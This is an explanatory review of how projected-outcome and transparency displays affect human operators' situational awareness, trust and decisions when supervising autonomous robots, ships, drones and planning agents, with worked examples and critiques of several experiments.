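# Projected-outcome displays and operator situational awareness in autonomous systems

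## Situational awareness and what a projected-outcome display adds

A projected-outcome display shows a human operator the likely result of each available option before the operator chooses one. The operator may be a soldier supervising an uncrewed vehicle, a ship's officer, a pilot, or the driver of a partly automated car. The display can range from a predicted arrival time to a robot's warning that carrying out an order will hurt somebody. It often comes with an advisory, which is a machine's recommendation for or against an action. The operator can reject this recommendation.

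Designers usually justify projected-outcome displays by saying they improve situational awareness (SA), which loosely means knowing what is going on. The term came from military aviation, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, adopted it in the 1980s. Designers hope that an operator who can see the consequences of each option will understand the situation better and therefore decide better. But better understanding may not improve the operator's decisions, and an operator who does whatever the machine recommends may decide better without understanding the situation at all.

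### Three levels and two routes

The engineer Mica Endsley gave SA its standard definition in 1988 and built a full model around it in 1995. Under this definition, a person with SA perceives the things that matter in their surroundings within a span of space and time (Level 1, perception), understands what they mean together (Level 2, comprehension), and can project their state in the near future (Level 3, projection). Other definitions exist, but Endsley's is the most widely used. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews of the field, and all 14 referred to it.

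An invented case illustrates the levels. An operator at a base supervises an uncrewed truck carrying medical supplies to an outpost whose staff want them within the hour. The truck has 30 litres of fuel and has stopped at a fork. It can take the river road, which is short but crosses a ford, or the ridge track, which is longer, steep and dry. Water at the ford is 40 cm deep and rising by 0.6 cm a minute, and the truck can wade through up to 60 cm.

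An operator with Level 1 SA has noticed these figures. Even an experienced operator lacks it if they have not looked at the river gauge. Level 2 is understanding what the figures mean for this job. The truck could cross the ford now, but its 20 cm margin is shrinking, and 30 litres is plenty for the road but only just enough for the ridge. Level 3 is projecting what will happen. The truck needs 25 minutes to reach the ford, by which time the water will be about 40 + (25 × 0.6) = 55 cm deep. That is only 5 cm below the limit, and a little more rain would strand the truck. The operator has to project ahead to see this risk, because the river's present state does not look alarming.

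Here is what three kinds of display might put on the operator's screen.

| Display | River road | Ridge track |
|---|---|---|
| Status and plan | Proposed route. Ford 40 cm deep and rising. Fuel in tank: 30 litres | Alternative route. Surface dry. Fuel in tank: 30 litres |
| Reasons | Ranked first because it is faster; water is below the 60 cm wading limit | Ranked second because the climb costs time and fuel |
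| Predicted outcomes | Arrives in 40 minutes with 16 litres left; ford about 55 cm deep on arrival; 20% chance of stranding | Arrives in 55 minutes with 6 litres left; 3% chance of stranding |

Only the bottom row is a projected-outcome display. It saves the operator the arithmetic and adds the 20% figure, which has to come from some model of rainfall and rivers and which the operator could hardly work out alone. The operator still has to decide whether saving 15 minutes and 10 litres on the river road is worth a much larger chance of losing the delivery, and that depends on how badly the outpost needs the supplies.

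Endsley's model separates SA from the decision that follows it. Good SA makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one. For this reason, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a guide for people who test military systems, warns against inferring an operator's SA from the result alone. Wickens's *Situation Awareness* (2015) also separates SA from choice and action, and it singles out Level 3 as both important and difficult.

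### From what a person knows to what a machine shows

Endsley's three levels describe a person's knowledge but do not specify what a designer should put on a screen. Deciding what to display is harder when part of the situation is a machine with its own plans. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, applies the three levels to the machine in a scheme called the SAT model, after the report's title. Transparency here means how much a system shows of its plans, reasons and predictions.

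At SAT Level 1 the machine shows its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. At SAT Level 2 it shows the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints it took into account. At SAT Level 3 it shows the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions. The table's rows follow this order. The scheme also draws on earlier work by the engineer John Lee, who argued that operators need to see a system's purpose, process (how its algorithm works and where it stops working) and performance, along with the history of all three.

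The two models number their levels the same way but structure them differently. In Endsley's model, the levels build on each other and SA is the cumulative result, whereas the levels in the SAT model are separate kinds of information, and a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. For an operator with two minutes to decide at the fork, "river road, 40 minutes, 20% chance of stranding" may be enough, and the explanation of the ranking can be shown later.

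That design advice is sensible, but it makes it easy to confuse awareness of the situation with awareness of the machine's plan. Suppose the river gauge jammed an hour ago. An operator who has read the whole screen can correctly state the truck's route, reasons and forecast, but will still be wrong about the river. If instead the outpost has radioed to report a flood, the operator has better information about the river than the truck does, but may not know that the truck will set off down the river road unless somebody stops it. A safe decision requires knowledge of both the situation and the plan, and a display of the machine's predictions informs the operator about the situation only as far as the machine's information is accurate. An experimenter's choice of question therefore matters. "Which route does the truck propose?" tests awareness of the plan, while "How deep is the ford?" tests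 awareness of the situation. Experiments on the SAT model, with a robot squad member or with planners for several uncrewed vehicles, can produce different results for the two.

Automation can itself reduce an operator's situational awareness (SA). The 2023 testers' guide describes an experiment by Endsley in which operators monitoring a fully automated system had lower Level 2 SA (understanding of what is happening) than operators working with partial automation or none. A projected-outcome display partly remedies this problem, but also partly adds to it by automating another piece of the operator's thinking.

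Chen and colleagues expect the operator's workload to rise with each layer of information, because there is more to read, but they also expect computed projections to offset some of the added effort. They leave the question of which effect is larger to experiment.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

How often operators take a machine's advice is a poor measure of success, because some of the advice will be wrong. Chen and colleagues use a better measure from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with telling real signals from noise. It sorts each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the operator took it.

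| | Advice is correct | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Hit | Misuse |
| Operator rejects | Disuse | Correct rejection |

Operators who trust a machine too much accept its wrong recommendations (misuse), and those who trust it too little reject its correct ones (disuse). Suppose the truck's planner makes 100 recommendations over a month, and 80 are correct. One operator accepts them all, which gives 80 hits and 20 cases of misuse. Another accepts 72 of the correct recommendations and 4 of the wrong ones, which gives 72 hits, 8 cases of disuse, 4 of misuse and 16 correct rejections. The second operator accepts only 76 recommendations but decides correctly 88 times. If a new display led that operator to accept everything, acceptance would rise by 24 percentage points, but correct decisions would fall to 80.

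Chen and colleagues argue that an operator's trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the machine is. Transparency should therefore not always raise trust, because a display that reveals an unreliable machine ought to lower it.

Their scheme also includes the case of an operator who rightly rejects bad advice but then makes a different wrong choice. This cannot happen when there are only two routes and one is good, but it can when there are a dozen. An experiment that records only whether the operator rejected the advice will miss this error.

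They also distinguish reliance from compliance, two habits that people tend to lump together as "trust". In their usage, reliance concerns how many sources an operator consults, and compliance concerns whether the operator does what the machine proposes. An operator who looks only at the planner's screen but regularly overrules the planner shows high reliance and low compliance.

Using the grid requires someone to decide whether the advice was correct, and the outcome alone doesn't settle that. If the truck takes the river road at a 20% risk and gets stuck, the recommendation may still have been the best one available. Experimenters avoid this problem by fixing the right answer to each scenario beforehand. Operators at work don't have a predetermined answer, and if they learn about their hits and misuses at all, they mostly do so from how things turned out.

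### Three instruments and their blind spots

Moens and colleagues counted 38 tools for measuring situational awareness. Research on displays relies mainly on two of them, SAGAT and SART, along with the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire.

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation, hides the displays and questions the operator about the situation, then checks the answers against what was true in the simulation. In the flight-simulator experiment of *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each. They had to turn to the right to write their answers, so that they could not see the instruments, and were scored on the number they got correct. For the truck, a Level 1 question would be "How deep is the ford?", a Level 2 question "Which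 route leaves the smaller fuel reserve?", and a Level 3 question "How deep will the ford be when the truck arrives?"

SAGAT has the best evidence behind it of any SA measure, and Moens and colleagues recommend it as current best practice, though they note that it is awkward to use. Much of the awkwardness comes from having to freeze the task to ask questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out that this is difficult in real traffic, which experimenters can't pause. An alternative, SPAM, asks questions while the task continues. Experimenters using SAGAT also have to write new questions for every task, and the test measures only what those questions cover.

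If a projected-outcome display has just shown "55 cm on arrival", an operator can answer the Level 3 question correctly from memory without having projected anything. The operator does in a sense know the answer, but a higher Level 3 score in such an experiment may show only that operators read the display. It doesn't measure how they would cope if the prediction were wrong.

SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, skips the questions and has operators rate themselves after the task, on their understanding of the situation (U), the demands on their attention (D) and the attention they had to supply (S). The usual score is

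SA = U − (D − S).

If an operator rates understanding at 5 out of 7, demand at 6 and supply at 4, the SART score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. On a quieter day, the same operator understands just as much but rates demand at only 3, so the score doubles to 5 − (3 − 4) = 6. Critics therefore complain that SART largely measures workload. It also cannot detect ignorance that operators are unaware of. Someone who never noticed the river rising may sincerely report an excellent grasp of the situation. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* reports that SART predicts mission performance only weakly and does not predict scores on objective question-based tests such as SAGAT. When a display raises SART scores but leaves SAGAT scores unchanged, the safest interpretation is that operators felt better informed.

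The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) measures workload, not situational awareness. Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the researcher combines the six ratings into one score. Its weakness in this field is that a low score can mean either that the display made the job easier or that the operator stopped checking the machine, which also feels like less work.

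### Is the idea circular, or too linear?

SA has long had serious critics. The sharpest criticism came in 2004, when Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called it a "folk model", meaning common sense presented as an explanation. *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), an editorial introducing a debate on the subject, summarises the charge as one of circularity. An investigator explains the stranded truck by saying that the operator lost SA, then cites the stranded truck as evidence of that loss. In the 2015 debate, Dekker also objected on moral grounds that talk of lost SA blames an individual and excuses the surrounding system.

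Endsley replied in the same debate that SA is a distinct construct with a theory behind it, that it helps to diagnose design problems, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator. Endsley has the stronger argument on circularity, provided that researchers measure SA separately from the outcome. Researchers using SAGAT do this by questioning the operator about the ford before anybody knows whether the truck will get across. If SA were just another name for success, it would correlate perfectly with performance, but the correlation is far from perfect.

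Researchers disagree about how strongly SA correlates with performance. Endsley pooled published results and found high correlations, averaging about 0.46 across the measures. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 38 of the same papers and found that the averages included only effects that had reached or approached statistical significance, which excluded about half of the 241 reported. When all the effects were included, the correlation fell to 0.29. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in performance associated with SA, which is about 21% on Endsley's figure and about 8% on the full set. Bakdash and colleagues also point out that keeping only the results in which SA predicted performance reintroduces circularity. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome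 of situation awareness* (2026), again found a moderate positive association with task performance. SA can therefore be measured, but it is too weakly related to performance to be used as a substitute for it. A display that improves SAGAT scores does not necessarily improve decisions, so the decisions need to be checked too.

Other critics find the three levels of perception, comprehension and projection too linear. They argue that what people expect steers what they look at, and what they see changes what they expect, in a continuous loop. For example, an operator who knows that a river floods every spring will check the gauge because of that expectation, so projection comes before perception. Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, answers that this criticism misreads the model, whose levels rank how good someone's awareness is and do not prescribe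 an order of steps. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* explains that a person who understands the situation has better SA than one who reads data off a screen without understanding it. Endsley's reply seems fair, though people usually draw the model as boxes and arrows, which invites the mistake.

A third group, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton, treats SA as a property of the whole system of people and equipment, not of the operator's mind. On this view, a correct forecast on a projected-outcome display counts towards the system's SA as soon as it appears. Endsley argues that information in a device is not awareness, because devices are not aware of anything, so the forecast counts only once the operator has taken it in. Researchers who measure SA by questioning the operator have in practice adopted Endsley's view.

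### Where pilots' awareness fails

The best-known evidence suggests that operators need more help with perceiving information than with projection, the highest level of SA. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley classified the SA errors described in incident reports that American aircrew and controllers had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. About 76% of the errors arose at Level 1, where the information was missing or hard to make out, or the person failed to look at it, misread it or forgot it. Some 20% arose at Level 2, and only about 3% at Level 3.

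Faulty projection accounted for roughly one error in thirty, which is discouraging for anyone building a display that does the operator's projecting, though the figure should be discounted somewhat. The researchers found their reports by searching for the term "situational awareness", so the sample consists of incidents that somebody had already described that way after things went wrong, the practice Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. The counting method also favours Level 1. A pilot who never sees the altimeter will also misjudge where the aircraft is heading, but the error is counted as a failure to perceive. Finally, the sample covered crews and controllers in the aviation of the time, who may have been better at projecting a familiar kind of flight than a newcomer is at predicting what an uncrewed truck will do.

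Even so, 76% is too large a share to dismiss, and it matters for design. A predicted outcome can repair a Level 1 failure by drawing attention to something the operator had overlooked. For example, "20% chance of stranding" is a good reason to check the river gauge. But the prediction can also cause a Level 1 failure if the operator reads the 20% and feels no need to check. The machine's forecast, like the pilot's, is only as good as the readings it is based on. If the gauge jammed at 40 cm, the truck's planner would keep producing precise, reassuring estimates while the water rose past the wading limit. An operator who saw only the forecast would have no way to catch this, but might catch it if the display also showed the gauge reading and that it was an hour old.

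## A robot squad member and a ship's collision-avoidance system: does awareness improve?

An experimenter can test whether predictions improve situational awareness (SA) by giving operators the same display with and without predictions, then questioning them about the situation. Only one of the five experiments below added predictions and changed nothing else, and SA improved modestly. Three others changed several things at once, and the fifth used a single display throughout.

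### A robot mule and its icons

The US Army's Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated ground robot. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's experiments, describes it as a robotic mule. It carries an infantry squad's supplies towards a meeting point and selects its own actions, such as moving on, going round an obstacle or seeking cover. Its software also predicts how much battery charge and other resources the selected action will use. In the experiments described here, the operator only watched and did not have to approve routes or overrule the robot, so the results concern awareness and cannot show whether anyone made better decisions.

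Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, ran the first experiment, with 45 students in three groups of 15. Each student watched a small vehicle icon follow a preset path across a map, in six scenarios. What else they saw followed the levels of the SAT model:

- The status group saw four icons for the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications, coloured green, yellow or red according to their state.
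- The reasons group also saw coloured zones on the map for shelling, radio conditions and terrain. A red zone was a hazard, such as jamming, and a green zone was a help, such as smooth ground. The zones explained why the robot was losing resources.
- The projection group saw all of this and a second set of icons, which gave the expected state of the same four resources at the end of the scenario. Faded zones marked places where the robot's information was uncertain.

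The experimenters asked eight questions three times in each scenario. The table gives average scores on five of them.

| Question | Status group | Reasons group | Projection group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource should the robot worry about least? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
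| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The big differences in the last two rows mean little, because the status group's display had no hazard zones and those students could only guess. Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left such questions out when they compared all three groups. On the four questions they kept, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. An overall statistical test found some effect of the display, but no two groups differed reliably on any single question. The reasons group and the projection group were practically indistinguishable.

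This result is only weak evidence against predictions, because none of the eight test questions was about what was going to happen. A student who had studied the predicted icons closely would have known how the robot was likely to end up, but that knowledge would not have raised their score.

Few students seem to have studied the predicted icons. When the experimenters asked which parts of the screen had been useful, 12 of the 15 people in the projection group named the current-status icons and nobody named the predicted ones. Boyce and colleagues suggest that future designs should make the two sets look less alike.

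The evidence on trust was weak. On one questionnaire, the reasons group's average trust rose from 57 to 61 over the session, while the other two groups fell by a point or two. But the projection group had started higher and finished at 60, almost level with the reasons group. Another trust questionnaire showed no such pattern. Workload on the NASA-TLX was 38, 37 and 41 out of 100 for the three groups, too close to count as a difference. Boyce and colleagues thought the experiment was better treated as a pilot study because each group had 15 people.

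### Predictions with and without uncertainty

Another flaw in the first experiment was that the projection group received predictions and uncertainty together, so nobody could tell whether one had cancelled out the other. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) explains that the Army team planned its follow-up to separate them. The follow-up's results first appeared in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016), and then in a journal version, *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017).

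The team redesigned the screen around a small panel that a soldier could take in at a glance. One icon showed the robot's current goal or plan. Another showed its main priority, such as saving time or battery. A third showed the predicted outcome. Red blocks beside it showed the expected loss, with one for low, two for moderate and three for severe. Faded blocks showed uncertainty. For example, one solid block and one faded block beside a battery icon meant that the robot would certainly lose a little charge and might lose more. On the map, a larger, fainter area around a hazard meant that the hazard's exact position was uncertain.

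Sixty participants used four versions of this screen, in varying order, while also watching a virtual landscape for threats. The plainest version showed only the robot's plan. The second added its motive, the third also included the prediction, and the fourth also included the uncertainty. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused for questions in the style of SAGAT, a test of situational awareness. They covered the robot's status, its reasons and the expected results of its actions.

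Bhaskara (2017) reports in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that scores on Level 1 questions, about status, were the same on all four screens. Participants did better on Level 3 questions, about what would happen, with the prediction than with either of the plainer screens. They also did better on Level 2 questions, about the robot's reasons, with the prediction than with plan and motive alone. Trust was highest with the prediction, and workload did not change.

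Predictions did improve awareness in the one experiment that isolated them, but only slightly. Going by the effect sizes in the 2018 review, the choice of screen accounted for about 6 or 7% of the variation in SA scores. The Level 3 gain may also reflect only memory of the red blocks. The Level 2 gain is more interesting because the motive icon was the same with and without the prediction. Perhaps it is easier to understand why a robot is taking a detour once you can see the detour's expected effects. But Level 2 scores with the prediction were not reliably higher than with the plainest screen, which had no motive icon, and that is odd if predictions help people understand the robot's reasons.

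Accounts differ on what happened when the team added uncertainty to the display. Cha and colleagues write that the gains seemed to disappear, and Bhaskara takes the result as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people. The 2018 review reports only that there was no further benefit. This milder reading is safer, because participants who saw the uncertainty no longer did reliably better than they had on the plainer screens, but they also did not do reliably worse than with the prediction alone. Their scores may have fallen slightly or not at all. If they did fall, overload is only one possible reason. Another is that a solid block and a faded one are harder to turn into a single right answer than two solid ones, which is appropriate when the outcome is in doubt.

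The follow-up also differed from the 2015 experiment in other ways, and any of them could explain its better result. The team had redrawn the icons and added questions about the future. It also had 60 people who each used every screen, which makes small differences much easier to detect than three separate groups of 15. We therefore can't conclude that predictions failed in 2015 because uncertainty came with them. The team also never showed predictions without the motive, the pared-down display that Chen and colleagues had suggested for operators short of time. Bhaskara points out that nobody had tested it.

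Both experiments measured awareness of the robot more than awareness of the surroundings. Cha and colleagues describe a third study in the series that separates the two. In it, the robot sometimes misinterprets its squad's actions, as when the soldiers drop down to crawl under an obstacle and the robot takes this as a reaction to incoming fire. An operator who knew only the robot's goal, motive and forecast at that moment would understand the robot but wrongly believe the squad was under fire.

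### From the radar's trial manoeuvre to ships that steer themselves

Ships' officers have used a projected-outcome display for decades. Radar sets that track other vessels automatically usually include a function called the trial manoeuvre. The officer enters a proposed change of course or speed, and the screen shows how close each tracked vessel would then come, while the ship keeps its current course and speed.

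The calculation is simple. Let r be the other vessel's position relative to the officer's own ship, and v its velocity relative to that ship. The time until the two are closest is

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance between them at that moment is |r + tv|.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another vessel is 6 nautical miles to the east and 6 to the north, heading west at 12 knots. If neither turns, they will collide in 30 minutes. The officer simulates a 30-degree turn to the right on the radar, which predicts that the vessels will pass 2.2 nautical miles apart after about 24 minutes (ignoring the time the ship takes to turn). The officer can also simulate turns of 20 or 40 degrees and compare the results before changing course.

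The prediction assumes that the other vessel keeps its course and speed. If its officer turns 30 degrees to the left at the same moment, the two turns cancel out and the ships collide after 22 minutes. Under the international collision rules, that officer should avoid such a turn where possible, so the assumption is usually a good one. But the other ship may still turn, and an officer using the display who forgets the assumption will trust the predicted 2.2 miles too much.

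With a trial manoeuvre, the officer thinks of an option and the radar works out the consequence. An autonomous collision-avoidance system does both, and a person has to judge whether the option is a good one. That person may be ashore. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes operators at a remote control position who monitor the ship, assist it and take over when necessary. To do this, they must understand the traffic around a ship they are not aboard.

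Van de Merwe (2023) divides the work of a ship's collision-avoidance system into detecting what is nearby, analysing it, planning an action and carrying it out. A designer can display the output of each stage: the detected objects, a picture of the risk, the planned manoeuvre and its progress.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. To test how much information navigators need, they used four versions of the display that showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

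The navigators' SA improved as the display showed more information, and their workload did not rise. Complex traffic raised workload and generally lowered SA, whichever display they used. On Level 2 questions, however, navigators with the fuller displays understood the system's reasoning about as well in heavy traffic as in light. This is useful because heavy traffic is when a supervisor most needs to follow what the system is doing.

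Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. This may also help explain the flat workload scores, because people who can read at their own pace may take longer instead of trying harder. The extra reading time would matter little in the invented encounter above, which leaves half an hour to spare, but in a crowded strait it could use up the time available for a safe turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with such displays where time is critical.

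This experiment improves on the Army's by testing navigators rather than students, but it is weaker evidence about predictions. The versions of the display differed in the reasons and input data they showed as well as the plans, so the gain in SA can't be attributed to the plans alone. Much of the gain was also in the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning rather than of the traffic.

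### Six pilots and fifteen drones

More recent work has studied what happens to each level of SA when one person supervises many machines. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality headset display in which a miniature three-dimensional city appears to float in front of the operator. Drones move around the buildings, inspecting them automatically. The operator can see each building's finished and unfinished surfaces, the points each drone still has to visit and its current path. The operator can zoom in, take manual control of one drone or give it a new route.

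Six experienced drone pilots each supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes at a time. The experimenters paused each session three times and asked SAGAT questions about the mission and the drones. To test projection, they asked which building the fleet would finish next and how many drones were likely to stop working automatically within the next minute. A perfect score is 1.

| Questions about | SA level | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
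|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission | Comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission | Projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Drones | Perception | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drones | Comprehension | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drones | Projection | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The pilots' awareness of the drones' condition dropped sharply between 5 and 10 drones. Their average SART score, a self-rating of SA, fell from 7.7 with 5 drones to 4.8 with 15, and their workload ratings rose. With a small fleet they had time to plan, for instance by sending drones to finish the smaller buildings first, but with 15 they mostly waited for alarms and dealt with whatever had gone wrong. Xu and colleagues put the practical limit at 5 to 10 drones.

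Only the score for perception of the mission rose steadily with fleet size. Xu and colleagues credit the display, which fills in scanned surfaces as the drones work. A simpler explanation may be that the answer became easier to guess. Participants had to say which buildings had drones working on them, and with 15 drones in the air and only five buildings, "all of them" is a good guess.

Between 5 and 10 drones, the pilots' projection of the drones' condition held up better than their perception or comprehension. The display drew each drone's future path, which may have helped, but the experiment cannot show what the paths contributed because no pilot used a version without them. With only six pilots, one person's bad session could also move an average a long way. Larger fleets had more GPS failures too, so the pilots had more problems to handle as well as more drones to watch.

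The pilots' comments are more informative on this point. Several wanted more advance information than the display gave them, especially the drones' routes before take-off. One said that knowing where each drone would go, and which surface it would start on, would help in deciding where to look. This use of a prediction differs from the one in the Army's robot experiments, and it could help with perception as well as projection.

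### Army aviators and a disputed panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, reached the opposite conclusion about showing operators more information. They tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, on a desktop simulation with four simultaneous jobs: responding to warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. Software estimated the aviators' workload from moment to moment and could take over any job when the estimate went too high.

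Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the software would act, and let the aviator adjust some of its settings. The experimenters also varied whether the software took over jobs and handed them back on its own ("forced" sessions) or only made suggestions ("voluntary" sessions).

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and harmed both comprehension and projection, and they recommend hiding it during demanding phases of flight. However, their averages support only the claim that it harmed comprehension.

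| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Vogl and colleagues say that a higher score on the first three rows means better awareness. By that measure, projection was far better with the panel, averaging 0.63 against 0.29, which contradicts their conclusion about projection. They probably misread a minus sign. Their conclusion relies on a statistical function that gives projection scores a negative weight, so a high value goes with poor projection, but they interpret it as good projection. Alternatively, the error may be in the scoring. They scored some numerical answers by how far they were from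 the truth, and if they forgot to reverse those scores, a high number would mean a worse answer. Until somebody establishes which explanation is right, this experiment is weak evidence about projection in either direction.

The claim about workload has a similar problem. The aviators' NASA-TLX ratings of their own workload hardly changed. The reported increase comes mainly from measures of task performance, especially multitasking efficiency. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of that measure in their analysis so that higher numbers meant more workload. The table uses the original sign and shows that the aviators multitasked more efficiently with the panel, which suggests less workload, if anything.

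Even with the signs resolved, the experiment would not isolate the effect of predictions, because the panel added workload estimates, limits and adjustable settings all at once. The software projected the aviator's own workload five seconds ahead, which is quite different from projecting the consequences of choosing one option over another. One of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, and a good answer to that seems unlikely to reveal much about anyone's ability to fly.

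The finding about who decides is more solid. Comprehension was clearly better when the aviators controlled the handovers themselves, with or without the panel. This fits older evidence that people lose track of a system that runs without them. Part of the difference also comes from the questions, one of which asked which jobs the software had taken over in the previous round. An aviator who had personally approved each takeover would easily remember that.

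## Choosing between two plans for uncrewed vehicles

In the Army's robot-mule experiments, researchers measured the operator's situational awareness (SA) but gave the operator nothing to decide. In a related project, IMPACT, researchers did not measure SA, but counted how often operators were correct in accepting or rejecting a machine's plan.

The US Department of Defense funded IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a project to let one person direct a mixed group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles guarding a coastal base. "UxV" means an uncrewed vehicle of any kind. As *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* explains, the operator picks a "play", as a coach does in American football, rather than steering the vehicles. A play is a template, such as scouting a route with a certain number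 of aircraft and ground vehicles, and software fills in the details. Another goal was to have an agent, here meaning a planning program, that could recommend a play.

For the experiments, the Army's researchers built a simpler simulation and recruited college students to run it. Each student managed two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. For every mission, the agent offered Plan A, its recommendation, and Plan B, a backup. In three out of eight missions, Plan B was better because of information the student had but the agent lacked, such as fresh intelligence or a change in what the commander wanted. A student who accepted every recommendation would therefore choose correctly in five out of eight missions, or 62.5%.

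### One mission, from order to choice

The researchers used two versions of the screen. The later one is easier to follow, and it had three parts:

- **Maps.** Each plan had its own map showing the vehicles and their proposed routes. Faster vehicles had larger icons. A marker on each vehicle showed how long it would take to arrive.
- **Sliding scales.** Four upright scales stood side by side, for time, sensor coverage, fuel and the vehicles' general capability. The agent put the factor it considered most important on the left and made it the widest. Each plan was a circle on every scale, and a higher circle meant a better predicted result.
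- **Text.** A box gave the agent's reasons, its predictions and anything it was unsure of.

Uncertainty also appeared in the drawings, as faded vehicles and hollow circles.

Bhaskara quotes some of the text from a mission to search for a man. The messages and Plan B below are invented to complete the example.

Before the order to find the man arrives, the student watches the vehicles and receives four intelligence messages, only two of which will matter. One of these is a patrol report that the man has gone into thick woodland, where the commander expects a long search. After the order arrives, the agent recommends Plan A, which sends an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther. Plan B sends a slower aircraft that can stay in the air longer.

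The version of the screen determines what the student can work out. With the reasons, the student reads that Hawk is the fastest aircraft and that the agent has ranked time first. This ranking is a clue that Plan A may be the wrong choice, because the patrol report makes endurance more important than speed. With the predictions, the student also sees that Plan A will arrive sooner but that Plan B scores much higher on fuel. With the uncertainty, the text adds that the agent doesn't know how long the search will take and assumes "that the man will be found quickly". The patrol report directly contradicts this assumption, so the student should reject Plan A.

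Everything the agent displayed in this example was true, including that Hawk would arrive first. The recommendation was wrong because the agent gave speed too much weight, and the student could discover this only by comparing the screen with the messages.

### What reasons and uncertainty added

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the first experiment. Every student used three screens, for eight missions each. The simplest showed only the two plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a pie chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also showed what was uncertain, using see-through wedges and vehicles and a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

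The first two columns of figures below come from the rates and gains Bhaskara reports. The last two are calculated from them, given that the agent was right in five out of eight missions.

| Screen | Hits (correct advice accepted) | Correct rejections (wrong advice rejected) | All correct choices | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
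| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

The students accepted about the same share of the advice on all three screens, close to the ideal 62.5%. With the plainest screen, however, they often accepted the wrong recommendations and did only slightly better than someone who accepted everything. The fuller screens helped them tell good advice from bad, a difference that the acceptance rate alone would not have shown.

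Showing reasons improved both kinds of decision. Showing uncertainty added a reliable 14 points to correct rejections but only 2 points to hits, which was not a reliable difference. This makes sense if a note of uncertainty helps the operator see where to check. Students didn't reject more of the good advice, so the note probably didn't just make them more suspicious. Each student saw only three wrong recommendations per screen, so the 14-point gain is an increase from only about 2.0 correct rejections to 2.4.

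Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. According to Bhaskara, students trusted the agent more to suggest and make decisions when they saw reasons and uncertainty than when they saw only the plans, but their trust in its ability to analyse information stayed the same. The researchers had expected the lack of change because the information behind the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

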